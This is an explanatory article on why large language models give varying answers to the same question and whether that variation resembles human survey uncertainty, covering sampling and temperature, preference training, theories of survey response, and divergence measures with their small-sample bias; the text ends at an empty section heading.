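# Unstable answers from large language models, and whether they resemble human uncertainty

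## Why a model's answer changes, and why a person's does

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots use one to write their replies. It often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Sometimes only the phrasing changes, and sometimes a "yes" becomes a "no". People's answers also vary, both from one person to another and when the same person is asked again a month later. Some researchers have suggested that a model's variation resembles human variation closely enough to serve as evidence about it, so that a hundred runs of one model might partly replace a hundred respondents. Others consider it simply a reliability fault. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) contrasts the two views. Judging between them requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer.

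### From a prompt to an answer

A model handles text as tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or some similar fragment, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. When a user submits a prompt, the model computes one number for every token in that vocabulary, a raw score (or logit) for how well the token would continue the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, set out the arithmetic. The model condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers $h$, and for each token $i$ it holds another list, $w_i$, and a constant, $b_i$, both of which it learned in training. The score is

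$$z_i = w_i^\top h + b_i,$$

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and add the constant. After training, $w_i$ and $b_i$ stay fixed. Only $h$ depends on the text, so any change to the prompt, even an extra comma, can in principle move every score.

Scores can be negative, and they need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

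$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Take a question with three possible answers, A, B and C, each one token long, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that every other token scores too low to matter. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Other temperatures give other shares from the same scores (rounding keeps some rows from summing to exactly 100):

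| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Temperature changes the ratio between the probabilities of two answers but not their ranking. If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1, then at temperature $T$, A is $e^{(2-1)/T}$ times as probable as B. This ratio is 7.4 at temperature 0.5, 2.7 at temperature 1 and 1.6 at temperature 2. A model's *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to one fixed prompt. Most research on unstable answers studies the shape of this distribution or what changes it.

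The program still has to pick a token, a step that engineers call decoding. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so here it would return A every time. It is also called temperature zero, although the softmax formula divides by $T$ and is undefined at $T = 0$. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts a temperature of zero usually treats it as a special case and switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

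The alternative is to sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. The program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, answer A occupies the stretch from 0 to about 0.67, B the stretch from there to 0.91, and C the rest. The program then picks a number between 0 and 1 and returns the answer whose stretch contains it, so 0.70 gives B. A deterministic algorithm generates these numbers from a starting value, the seed, so they only look random. Someone who controls the seed and every other detail of the computation can replay a run exactly.

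Many systems trim the distribution before they sample from it. The common method is top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the other probabilities to zero, and rescales those that remain. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that keeping a fixed number of tokens can let in gibberish when the distribution is sharp and limit variety when it is flat, whereas the top-p set shrinks for sharp distributions and grows for flat ones.

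This trimming is useful for producing fluent prose, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to read an answer distribution as a picture of opinion. With $p$ at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, answers A and B together reach 91 per cent, so C drops out and the other two rise to 73 and 27 per cent. C had a 9 per cent share, yet it will not appear however many times the model is run. (At temperature 2, A and B reach only 81 per cent, and C survives.) Li and colleagues note that two of Meta's Llama models have a default temperature of 0.6 and a default top-p of 0.9 in the widely used Hugging Face software library. C would never appear under those defaults either.

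Most answers are many tokens long, and the model produces them one token at a time, appending each to the text and computing all the scores again. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of twenty tokens. A different token early in the answer changes $h$ at every later step, so two runs that first differ by one word can reach opposite conclusions.

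Many recent models also write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The probability of answer A is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, so a researcher can't read it from a single softmax calculation and has to estimate it by running the prompt many times and counting how often the model answers A.

On some of the strongest models, outside researchers can now only count answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature, top-p and token-probability settings whenever a model's reasoning is on, and nobody outside the company can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and top-p for models that always reason before replying. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5* lists a temperature of exactly 1 and a top-p of at least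 0.99 as the only values permitted for that earlier model. Experiments that set the temperature to zero, or sweep it from low to high, therefore cover only models that still expose the setting, and outside researchers cannot simply rerun them on these newer ones.

### Where the changes come from

A model's answer can change for three reasons: the random draw selects a different token, the arithmetic behind the token scores gives a different result, or the prompt itself is different.

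*Sampling noise* comes from the random draw. In the worked example, a hundred runs at temperature 1 would return A about 67 times, B about 24 times and C about 9 times, even though the question and the model stayed the same. Greedy decoding removes this noise completely.

*Numerical nondeterminism* arises because computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. It persists under greedy decoding because the order a server uses can depend on how many other requests it is handling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero on a large open model from the Qwen family. All thousand replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace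 as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, which may be why the model scored them closely enough for a rounding difference to change which one it chose.

*Prompt brittleness* is a change in a model's answers caused by a change in the prompt that leaves its meaning intact. Li and colleagues' examples include misspelling "rate" as "raet" and listing the permitted answers in reverse order. A careful human reader would take both versions as the same request, but their tokens differ, so $h$ and the scores differ too. A fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic do not prevent this, because the model is computing a different answer distribution. Detecting brittleness requires writing the question in more than one way, since repeating one prompt will not reveal it, even over a thousand runs.

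A model's answer can change because the question was unclear, which is easily confused with brittleness. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) call this problem prompt ambiguity in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*. One of their test questions asked for the cargo space of a sports utility vehicle without stating whether the rear seats were up or down, so two different figures could both be correct. When they sampled repeatedly from GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old, the answers to ambiguous questions tended to form more than one cluster. A rewording that specifies the seat position should change the answer, so a change counts as brittleness only when the question was already clear and the rewording added no information.

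It can be hard to tell whether a change in wording also changes the meaning. Adding "please" to an instruction surely doesn't, but replacing the answer "somewhat offensive" with a near-synonym might. One researcher could then count a shift in answers as a defect, while another counts the same shift as ordinary comprehension.

### How people's answers vary

Human answers to a fixed question also vary for distinct reasons. The most familiar is *between-person disagreement*, where different people give different answers. Li and colleagues borrow an example from research on emotion, in which some people label the sentence "the dog ran towards me" as joy and others as fear. The two groups imagine different dogs or have had different experiences with dogs, and neither has misread the sentence.

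Researchers who pay people (annotators) to label texts have traditionally treated disagreement among them as noise. They collect several labels for each text and keep only the majority choice as the "gold" label. Li and colleagues contrast this practice with Plank's 2022 argument that disagreement can also reflect subjectivity and the existence of several plausible views, in which case a majority vote discards information. In earlier work on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, Plank and co-authors found that annotators disagreed over cases that linguists themselves consider debatable, and that carelessness was not the main explanation. Some human disagreement is still just error, as when people click the wrong button or stop reading. The dispute over whether a model's variation is noise or information therefore partly continues an older one about the human labels that researchers compare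 it with.

*Within-person variation* is one person answering the same question differently on different occasions. Someone who rates a comment as slightly rude in the morning may call it neutral that evening, having learned nothing new about it. Researchers can observe this only by asking the same person more than once. If each respondent answers once and 70 per cent pick A, it could be that seven in ten people firmly hold A and the other three firmly reject it, or that everyone is unsure and would pick A on seven occasions out of ten. Single answers cannot distinguish these two populations. A model that returns A in 70 per cent of its runs matches both equally well, so any comparison between the model and the respondents is ambiguous too.

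Survey researchers have found that people's answers also shift with synonyms, question formats and the order of the options. Li and colleagues list two of the resulting biases, acquiescence (a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes) and recency (a tendency to pick the options that come last). This is the closest human counterpart to prompt brittleness, so a model's sensitivity to the order of the answers does not by itself prove that the model behaves unlike a person. A difference in how strong the effect is, or in which changes of wording trigger it, would be proof.

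### Mirror or measurement error

The argument that variation in a model's answers reflects variation among people starts from training. Developers train language models to predict text that a great many people wrote. Where those people differ, a good predictor should spread its probabilities over the things they might have written, and Li and colleagues consider it reasonable that a model's outputs should somehow reflect the variability in human labels. The 24 per cent probability that B had before the selection might therefore carry information about people, though the pseudo-random number that selects B on a particular run does not.

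The opposing view is that a model is a measuring instrument, and that an instrument has an error if it gives different readings of the same object. Server load and spelling mistakes come from the equipment and the operator. If they change the result, the sensible response on this view is to average over many runs and wordings or to repair the system. Either way, researchers should not report the variation as a finding about the public.

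In their abstract, Li and colleagues accept that the randomness of generation "may mimic existing uncertainty in human annotations", and they note that most researchers assume, without having checked, that prompt brittleness is unique to models. They ask whether this brittleness should "be considered problematic" or whether it "correctly reflects human annotation variances", and they tested the second possibility by giving people and models the same altered instructions. Their proposal does not cover numerical nondeterminism, which has no obvious human counterpart.

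The two views lead to different uses of the same data. Suppose a researcher runs the three-answer question a hundred times at temperature 1 and gets 67 As, 24 Bs and 9 Cs. A researcher who treats the model as a mirror of a population could publish those figures as an estimate of how that population divides. One who treats the variation as measurement error would report A and note that the model was unsteady. The first researcher also has to justify the choice of temperature, which the second can largely avoid doing. With the same scores, support for B would have been 12 per cent at temperature 0.5 and 31 per cent at temperature 2.

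## Theory: what the spread of one model's answers can stand for

A researcher who asks one model the same question repeatedly, gets 67 As, 24 Bs and 9 Cs, and publishes the result as an estimate of public opinion is confusing two distributions. The counts show how one model's answers vary, while a poll estimates how answers vary across a population when each person answers once. A third distribution is that of one person's answers over time. Researchers can observe it only in part, because nobody can ask a person the same question a hundred times and get a hundred fresh replies. A model can match the shape of either human distribution without reproducing what causes it.

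### What training puts in and what it takes out

We can expect a model to resemble a population because of the penalty developers use in the first and longest stage of training. Each time the model predicts a token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a stretch of text occurs a hundred times in the training data, and answer A follows it 45 times, B 10 times and C 45 times. The average penalty is smallest when the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 45, 10 and 45 per cent. A model that put nearly all the probability on A would incur a large penalty each time C came next.

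This argument has several gaps. People who write about a subject online are not a random sample of the public, and they may write things they would never tell an interviewer. Exact contexts rarely recur, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. The hundred continuations might come from a hundred writers with settled views or from a few who kept changing their minds. The penalty for that stretch of text is the same in both cases, so the model learns from it only the total spread, not how much of it lies within each writer.

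Later training changes the probabilities again. Developers collect judgements of which replies people (or other models) prefer, turn them into a numerical reward $R$, and adjust the model to earn more of it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of where this ends up. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of reply $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable distribution is

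$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

So training multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales. If raters of the 45/10/45 model's answers like A best, B a little less and C much less, the factors might be 45, 18 and 1. The products are then 2,025, 180 and 45, which rescale to 90, 8 and 2 per cent. C falls from joint first place to last, although nobody in the imagined population has changed their mind. Halving $\beta$ squares the factors and gives about 97, 3 and 0 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the replies that earn the highest reward.

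Preference training tends to narrow the spread of answers, but it doesn't have to. If raters liked all three answers equally, the factors would be equal and the split would stay at 45/10/45. But the objective doesn't reward covering the range of acceptable answers, which *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) gives as a reason why preference training often ends in low diversity. If raters prefer tactful or moderate replies, training will shift the distribution towards those replies, regardless of how public opinion is divided.

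### The same variance with nobody behind it

Even a model that escaped all this would match a population in only one respect. The law of total variance shows why. Let $X$ be an answer on a numerical scale and $P$ the person who gives it. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid P)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid P]).$$

The first term on the right is the average within-person variance, meaning how much a typical person's answers vary from one occasion to the next. The second is the variance between people's long-run averages.

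In a hypothetical survey with a five-point scale, half the people centre on 2 and half on 4. Each person gives their central answer on three occasions out of four and otherwise answers one point above or below it with equal chance, so each person's own variance is 0.25. The people's averages, 2 and 4, are each one point from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between people is 1 and the total variance is 1.25. If a researcher asks everyone again a month later, and each person's variation around their central answer is independent between the two occasions, the correlation between the two rounds is the between-person variance divided by the total, which is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

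A single poll of these people would return 6.25 per cent 1s, 37.5 per cent 2s, 12.5 per cent 3s, 37.5 per cent 4s and 6.25 per cent 5s. A model could have exactly those probabilities. A thousand runs would then have a variance close to 1.25, and a histogram of them would look just like the poll. But if the researcher runs the prompt another thousand times and pairs run 1 with run 1, run 2 with run 2 and so on, the correlation is zero, apart from chance. A run that returned 2 the first time is as likely as any other to return 4 the second time, because no individual persists from one round to the next. (This assumes a fresh conversation for each run. A model that has its earlier answer in front of it may well repeat it.)

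Independent draws from a single prompt can fully reproduce one kind of population, in which everybody wavers in the same way around the same average, so that all 1.25 of the variance is within-person and the human retest correlation is also zero. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, call such a population homogeneous and contrast it with a heterogeneous one, where individuals differ in lasting ways. They drew on an experiment in which people chose, twice for each word, which of 88 colour chips they most associated with it. One person's two choices were generally closer together than the choices of two different people, which points to a heterogeneous population.

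Murthy and colleagues then gave a version of the task to ten open models, simulating separate people with either higher temperatures or different opening contexts. People scored 15.82 on their measure of heterogeneity, and every model scored lower. Preference-trained models generally scored the same as or lower than closely related models without that training, as expected from the exponential formula. All ten were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

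A researcher can supply the missing individuals by writing a different persona into each prompt. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and asked GPT-5-mini to answer 15 attitude questions three times as each of 1,000 people. They split each answer into an overall mean, a stable part belonging to the persona and a part that changed from run to run. The stable part accounted for 82.5 per cent of the variance in the model's answers on average, so the differences between simulated individuals largely persisted across runs.

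If one persona stands for everyone who fits a description, repeated runs of it should differ as much as those people do. Suchecki and Florès found that their persona attributes left a variance of 0.808 unexplained among real respondents, on a scale where the total human variance is 1. The run-to-run variance was 0.098, about an eighth as much. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) likewise reports that, in an example using one survey item, almost all of 31 models gave nearly identical answers over twenty draws per persona.

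### Why temperature cannot restore the lost opinion

When a model's answers are too uniform, the obvious remedy is to raise the temperature. For an answer one token long, this changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T) \propto p_i^{1/T}.$$

The ranking of the answers stays as it was, so the most likely answer does too, as *Speak vs. Know* (2026) notes.

No temperature can make the model at 90/8/2 match a public that divides 45/10/45, because the model's share for B always stays between those for A and C, whereas B is the least popular answer among people. At temperature 2 the model's shares become 69, 21 and 10 per cent, and at temperature 5 they are 48, 30 and 22. A is then close to its human share, but B has three times its human share and C has half. Higher temperatures only bring all three closer to a third each. Even if the model ranked the answers as people do, that would not guarantee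 a match, because temperature is a single number that moves the model along one fixed path through the possible splits, and most splits lie off that path.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) explains that on an ordered scale, a higher temperature also tends to pull the average answer towards the centre. With A, B and C scored 1, 2 and 3, the 90/8/2 model averages 1.12 at temperature 1, 1.41 at temperature 2 and 1.74 at temperature 5. A researcher who raised the temperature to get more disagreement would also report a more moderate average, and the temperature setting would have caused both changes.

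Some distributions are so concentrated that changing the temperature within the ordinary range hardly affects them. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had people and the open model Llama 3.3 70B rate the ability of the person described in short sentences containing "even" or "only". People gave the "only" sentences an average of 4.31 out of 5, while the model gave them all a 5 on every run. On a subset of the sentences, the model's ratings were highly stable from temperature 0 to temperature 2. Brousse and Radpour conclude that variability across runs "reflects noise around a single fixed judgment". Their evidence comes from one model and one narrow kind of sentence, but highly concentrated distributions generally change little with temperature. If one answer has 99.99 per cent of the probability, doubling the temperature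 still leaves it with about 99 per cent.

When a model writes several tokens before it answers, changing the temperature can change which answer is most common. Suppose a model opens its reasoning in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The most common opening always leads to "yes" and the other two always lead to "no". At temperature 1, the answer is "no" 60 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.25, the probability of the most common opening rises to 61 per cent, so "yes" becomes the more common answer. Under greedy decoding, the answer is always "yes". Lowering the temperature keeps the openings in the same order of probability but reverses the order of the answers, because the probability of "no" is split between two openings.

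Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities in turn, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this gives a different distribution from sharpening the probabilities of complete passages. Sharpening whole passages favours openings with a few very likely continuations, while sharpening token by token favours openings with many less likely ones.

A reasoning model at 90/8/2 could therefore, in principle, move C above B at some other temperature. The order depends on how many lines of reasoning lead to each answer and how likely each line is. Those quantities need not follow the number of people who hold each opinion, so there is no obvious reason to expect a change in temperature to bring the model's answers closer to the human split. At high temperatures, the reasoning also starts to become incoherent.

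### Human answers as random draws

Several theories hold that people answer questions through a messier process than looking up a stored opinion and reporting it. If people simply reported stored opinions, comparing models with them would be far-fetched.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview would have been the better predictor. The pattern fitted a public in which some people had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at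 random. Taken literally, on an evenly divided two-sided question, thirteen in twenty implies that about 30 per cent held a firm view and 70 per cent answered at random. Converse found a nearly perfect fit for only one question, on the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electric power.

Other scholars, including Christopher Achen, replied that nearly everyone has a stable true attitude and that vague survey questions measure it badly. This view follows classical test theory, which treats an observed answer as a true score plus an error. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) considered both accounts inadequate. They objected that the "error" often makes up half or more of the variance in answers to an attitude question and that nobody had explained what produced it.

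Their theory starts from considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Its three axioms are that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, that they answer a question by averaging over whichever considerations are salient at that moment, and that salience depends partly on chance, with recently used considerations more likely to come to mind. In the simplest version, a person with eight considerations in favour and two against, who draws one at random, answers "in favour" 80 per cent of the time. If the same person draws three and goes with the majority, the figure rises to about 90 per cent, so thinking harder makes the answer more stable without changing any underlying belief.

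The theory accounts for how often people change their answers. When people were asked the same two questions six months apart, only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer to each question both times, and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. One teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May, citing a crisis in education, but in June wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The theory also accounts for effects of context. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of respondents were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73 per cent of those who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia.

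To test the first axiom, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers invite people to talk about three policy questions. When the interviewers asked about each side before taking an answer, roughly 75 per cent of people expressed at least some conflict, though asking this way probably drew out some of that conflict. When the interviewers took the answer first and then asked what had gone through people's minds, the figure was 36 to 48 per cent, which Zaller and Feldman regard as an underestimate.

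This is the closest parallel in survey research to a language model sampling one line of reasoning from many. But the theory describes variation within one person. The teacher still had the same set of considerations in June, and another respondent would have a different set. Repeated runs of one prompt therefore resemble repeated interviews with one ambivalent person, and the theory does not justify treating them as interviews with a thousand people.

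The three accounts also imply different targets for a model. In the earlier example of people centred on 2 and 4, on Achen's account a model should reproduce the variance of 1 between people, and the remaining 0.25 should be discarded as error. Zaller and Feldman would treat the 0.25 as evidence of real ambivalence. If Converse is right, a model that reproduced the whole spread of a poll might largely be reproducing random answers.

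Questions with a correct answer also provide evidence that one person's answers are draws from an internal distribution. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either one. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). Among 471 students who guessed again immediately, the mean squared error was 589 for first guesses, 615 for second guesses and 541 for the average of the two. Among 140 students who guessed again after three weeks, the figures were 517, 589 and 467.

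Averaging a person's two guesses does help, which suggests that the second guess contains some new information. Averaging would be unlikely to help if the person always retrieved the same stored number and then distorted it to comply with the request for a different guess. The gain is small, however, and the immediate group's figures imply that about four fifths of the squared error was common to both guesses. If the errors had been unrelated and centred on the truth, averaging would have roughly halved the squared error. Vul and Pashler also reported a larger benefit after the three-week delay, but the evidence for this is mixed. The extra benefit was significant only in comparison with the first guess in their data, and only in comparison with the second guess in the replication.

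Shared error similarly limits the benefit of averaging repeated runs of a model. Averaging a thousand runs removes nearly all of the sampling noise but leaves any mistake the runs have in common. A thousand people would share some mistakes too, but their mistakes would probably overlap less because they have read different things and lived in different places.

### Four sources of uncertainty in a reply

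The theories of human answers begin with people and extend to models by analogy. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting the Unknown*, begin with the model. They picture it as working in three steps: it extracts a task from the prompt, settles on the gist of a reply, and puts the gist into words. Uncertainty can enter at each step, and they name four sources of it:

- **Prompt underspecification:** a request for an email about a meeting leaves out the time, so the model has to fill one in.
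- **Model quality:** the prompt contains everything needed, but an imperfect model does not reliably get from the task to the right reply.
- **Task variability:** the task has no fixed answer, as when someone asks for the result of a fair coin toss.
- **Semantic redundancy:** the same reply can take different words, such as "two o'clock" and "14:00".

They measure uncertainty by entropy, written $H$, which is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the distribution spreads out. The 90/8/2 model has an entropy of 0.54 bits and the 45/10/45 public 1.37 bits. With $X$ for the prompt, $Z_x$ for the extracted task, $Z_y$ for the gist and $Y$ for the finished reply, their main theorem includes the bound

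$$H(Y \mid X) \le H(Z_x \mid X) + H(Z_y \mid Z_x) + H(Y \mid Z_y).$$

The terms on the right correspond to underspecification, model quality, and a remainder that combines task variability with redundancy. According to the theorem, total uncertainty falls as the prompt supplies more relevant information. If the model is ideal and the prompt is complete, only the remainder is left.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues deleted growing portions of 100 medical multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 replies to each version at temperature 1. The models' answers became more scattered and less accurate as information disappeared. The researchers wanted task variability to be zero, so they used questions with one correct answer, unlike opinion questions. They leave the question of whether models can replace human subjects to other work.

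It is unclear which of the four sources human disagreement belongs to. Suppose the prompt asks whether the government should spend less. If the answer depends on who is responding and the prompt doesn't say, the disagreement is underspecification, and describing the respondent should reduce it. If the question is more like the coin toss, the disagreement is task variability, and a better model should preserve it. The European survey data suggest that people fall between the two, since 31 facts about a respondent explained only about a fifth of the variance in their answers. GPT-5-mini's answers were much closer to the underspecified case, because the persona determined most of the reply.

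Prompt brittleness fits the scheme poorly too. The theorem compares prompts by the information in them, and misspelling a word or reversing a list of options does not change that information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the worked examples in a prompt can also affect the quality of a language model's replies, and that their theoretical model does not capture this. They expect such effects to matter less as language models improve, but this prediction does not follow from the theorem.

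### What theory leaves to measurement

Independent runs of one prompt cannot show the stable differences between individuals that a retest of real people would show, and changing the temperature cannot change how one-token answers rank by probability. The arguments so far do not establish how far preference training has moved a particular model from the text it learned from, because that depends on rewards and penalties that outsiders rarely see. They also do not establish how much of the human spread on a given question comes from individuals wavering and how much from lasting disagreement between them, because measuring that requires repeated interviews.

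The most useful open question is probably whether a model's answers vary on the same questions that divide people. They could do so even if the model is far too uniform. Suppose its answers were unanimous wherever people agree and split 97 to 3 wherever people split evenly. The percentages would be useless as estimates of opinion, but a researcher could still use them to find the contested questions. No theorem about training or temperature guarantees or rules out this pattern.

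## How the variation is measured and split into its sources

To test whether a model wavers on the questions that divide people, a researcher has to measure how much the answers to each question vary, and work out how much of that variation comes from random sampling, the wording and the questions themselves. Several measures of variation exist, but they don't always agree, and some are very inaccurate when there are only ten answers.

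### Measures for one question

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to understand, though the name covers two different quantities. One is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, which is 67 per cent for the hundred runs that returned 67 As, 24 Bs and 9 Cs. The other is the chance that two different runs agree. Those hundred runs make 4,950 pairs. The answers match in 2,211 pairs of As, 276 pairs of Bs and 36 pairs of Cs, for a total of 2,523 pairs, or 51 per cent. The second version has the advantage that its expected value does not depend on the number of runs, so having few runs makes it less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

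*Entropy* takes account of the whole answer distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms and in nats when calculated with natural logarithms (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The 67/24/9 split has an entropy of 1.19 bits, or 0.83 nats, and an even three-way split would have 1.58 bits. If the model never answered C and split 67/33 between A and B, the share of the most common answer would still be 67 per cent, but the entropy would drop to 0.91 bits.

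Some researchers use entropy to flag likely errors. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, put 130 prompts to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, five times each. Entropy could take only seven values, because five answers can split in only seven ways, from all alike to all different. Even so, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 64 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model (counting ties as half), compared with 50 per cent by chance. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that this method misses errors a model repeats every time, because identical answers have zero entropy.

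Comparing two prompts takes a different measure. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the prompt does. Suppose a rewording moves the model from 67/24/9 to 50/40/10. One run of each prompt will then disagree 56 per cent of the time, which looks like severe brittleness. But two runs of the original prompt disagree 49 per cent of the time anyway, and two runs of the reworded prompt 58 per cent. The *noise floor* is the average of those two figures, about 53 per cent, so the rewording itself accounts for only about 3 points. If the probabilities are $p_i$ under one prompt and $q_i$ under the other, the excess over the floor is exactly

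$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2,$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A researcher who measured the floor on the original prompt alone would have put the effect at 7 points. Under greedy decoding the floor is usually much lower, though numerical nondeterminism can keep it above zero.

A noise floor for the score on a whole test works in a similar way. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend a prediction interval, the range in which the result of future reruns should fall. If $n$ runs have a mean score of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the interval for the mean of $n'$ further runs is

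$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{1}{n'}},$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table and is large when $n$ is small. Three runs that score 80, 82 and 84 per cent have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95 per cent interval for a fourth run is then 72 to 92 per cent, so a reworded prompt that scored 75 would prove nothing. Ten runs with the same mean and standard deviation would narrow the interval to about 77 to 87.

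The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two answer distributions directly. Mix the distributions $p$ and $q$ half and half to get $m$. Then

$$D(p, q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q).$$

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) interprets the divergence as follows. Someone picks one of the two distributions at random and draws a single answer from it. The divergence is how much that answer reduces your uncertainty about which distribution it came from. It is zero when the distributions are identical and one bit (0.69 nats) when they have no answer in common.

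Averaging the model's 67/24/9 with the public's 45/10/45 gives a mixture of 56/17/27. The mixture has an entropy of 1.41 bits, while the model's 1.19 and the public's 1.37 average 1.28, so the divergence is 0.13 bits, or 0.09 nats. The divergence between the model's original answers and its answers after the rewording, 50/40/10, is only 0.016 nats. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, which turns 0.13 into 0.36, so figures from different papers may not be on the same scale.

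### The bias from small samples

These calculations used exact probabilities, but a researcher has only counts from samples. Two samples from the same distribution will rarely have identical counts, and because the divergence can't be negative, chance differences raise the estimate above its true value of zero.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, worked out how far for use in monitoring credit-risk models. If samples of $n$ and $n'$ answers come from the same distribution over $K$ labels, their divergence in nats behaves approximately like

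$$\tfrac{1}{8}\left(\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{1}{n'}\right)\chi^2_{K-1},$$

where $\chi^2_{K-1}$ is a standard random quantity that averages $K-1$. For two samples of equal size, the average divergence is therefore about $(K-1)/(4n)$.

An entropy calculated from a sample is too low on average, by roughly $(K-1)/(2n)$ nats, because chance makes a small sample look more lopsided than its source. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) uses this bias to derive the bias of the divergence, which is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two samples. With five labels ($K=5$) and ten answers per sample ($n=10$), each sample's entropy is about 0.2 nats too low. The mixture contains twenty answers, so its entropy is only about 0.1 nats too low, and the divergence is therefore about 0.1 nats too high.

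| Two samples from the same distribution, five equally likely labels | Approximate average divergence |
|---|---|
| 10 answers and 10 answers | 0.10 nats |
| 10 answers and 1,000 answers | 0.05 nats |
| 100 answers and 100 answers | 0.01 nats |

These are approximations, and the first is rough because ten answers over five labels give only two expected answers per label, while Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise at least five. An exact calculation for that case gives about 0.127.

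If ten people label a text and a researcher runs a model on it ten times, a model that matched the public perfectly would still score about 0.1 nats. That is roughly the distance between 67/24/9 and 45/10/45, where C is a rare answer in the first split and a joint favourite in the second. Extra runs of the model are easy to add, but they remove only half the bias, as the second row of the table shows. The other half comes from having asked only ten people.

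One remedy is to measure the floor with a permutation test, which Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest for small counts. The researcher pools the answers from both sources, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the divergence, then repeats this a thousand times. The observed divergence is evidence of a real difference only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. The bias shrinks more slowly with sample size for counts of words than for counts of a few fixed labels, because longer samples keep adding new words. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) finds that the bias scales with the number of different symbols in the sample divided by the sample's length.

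### When the answers are free text

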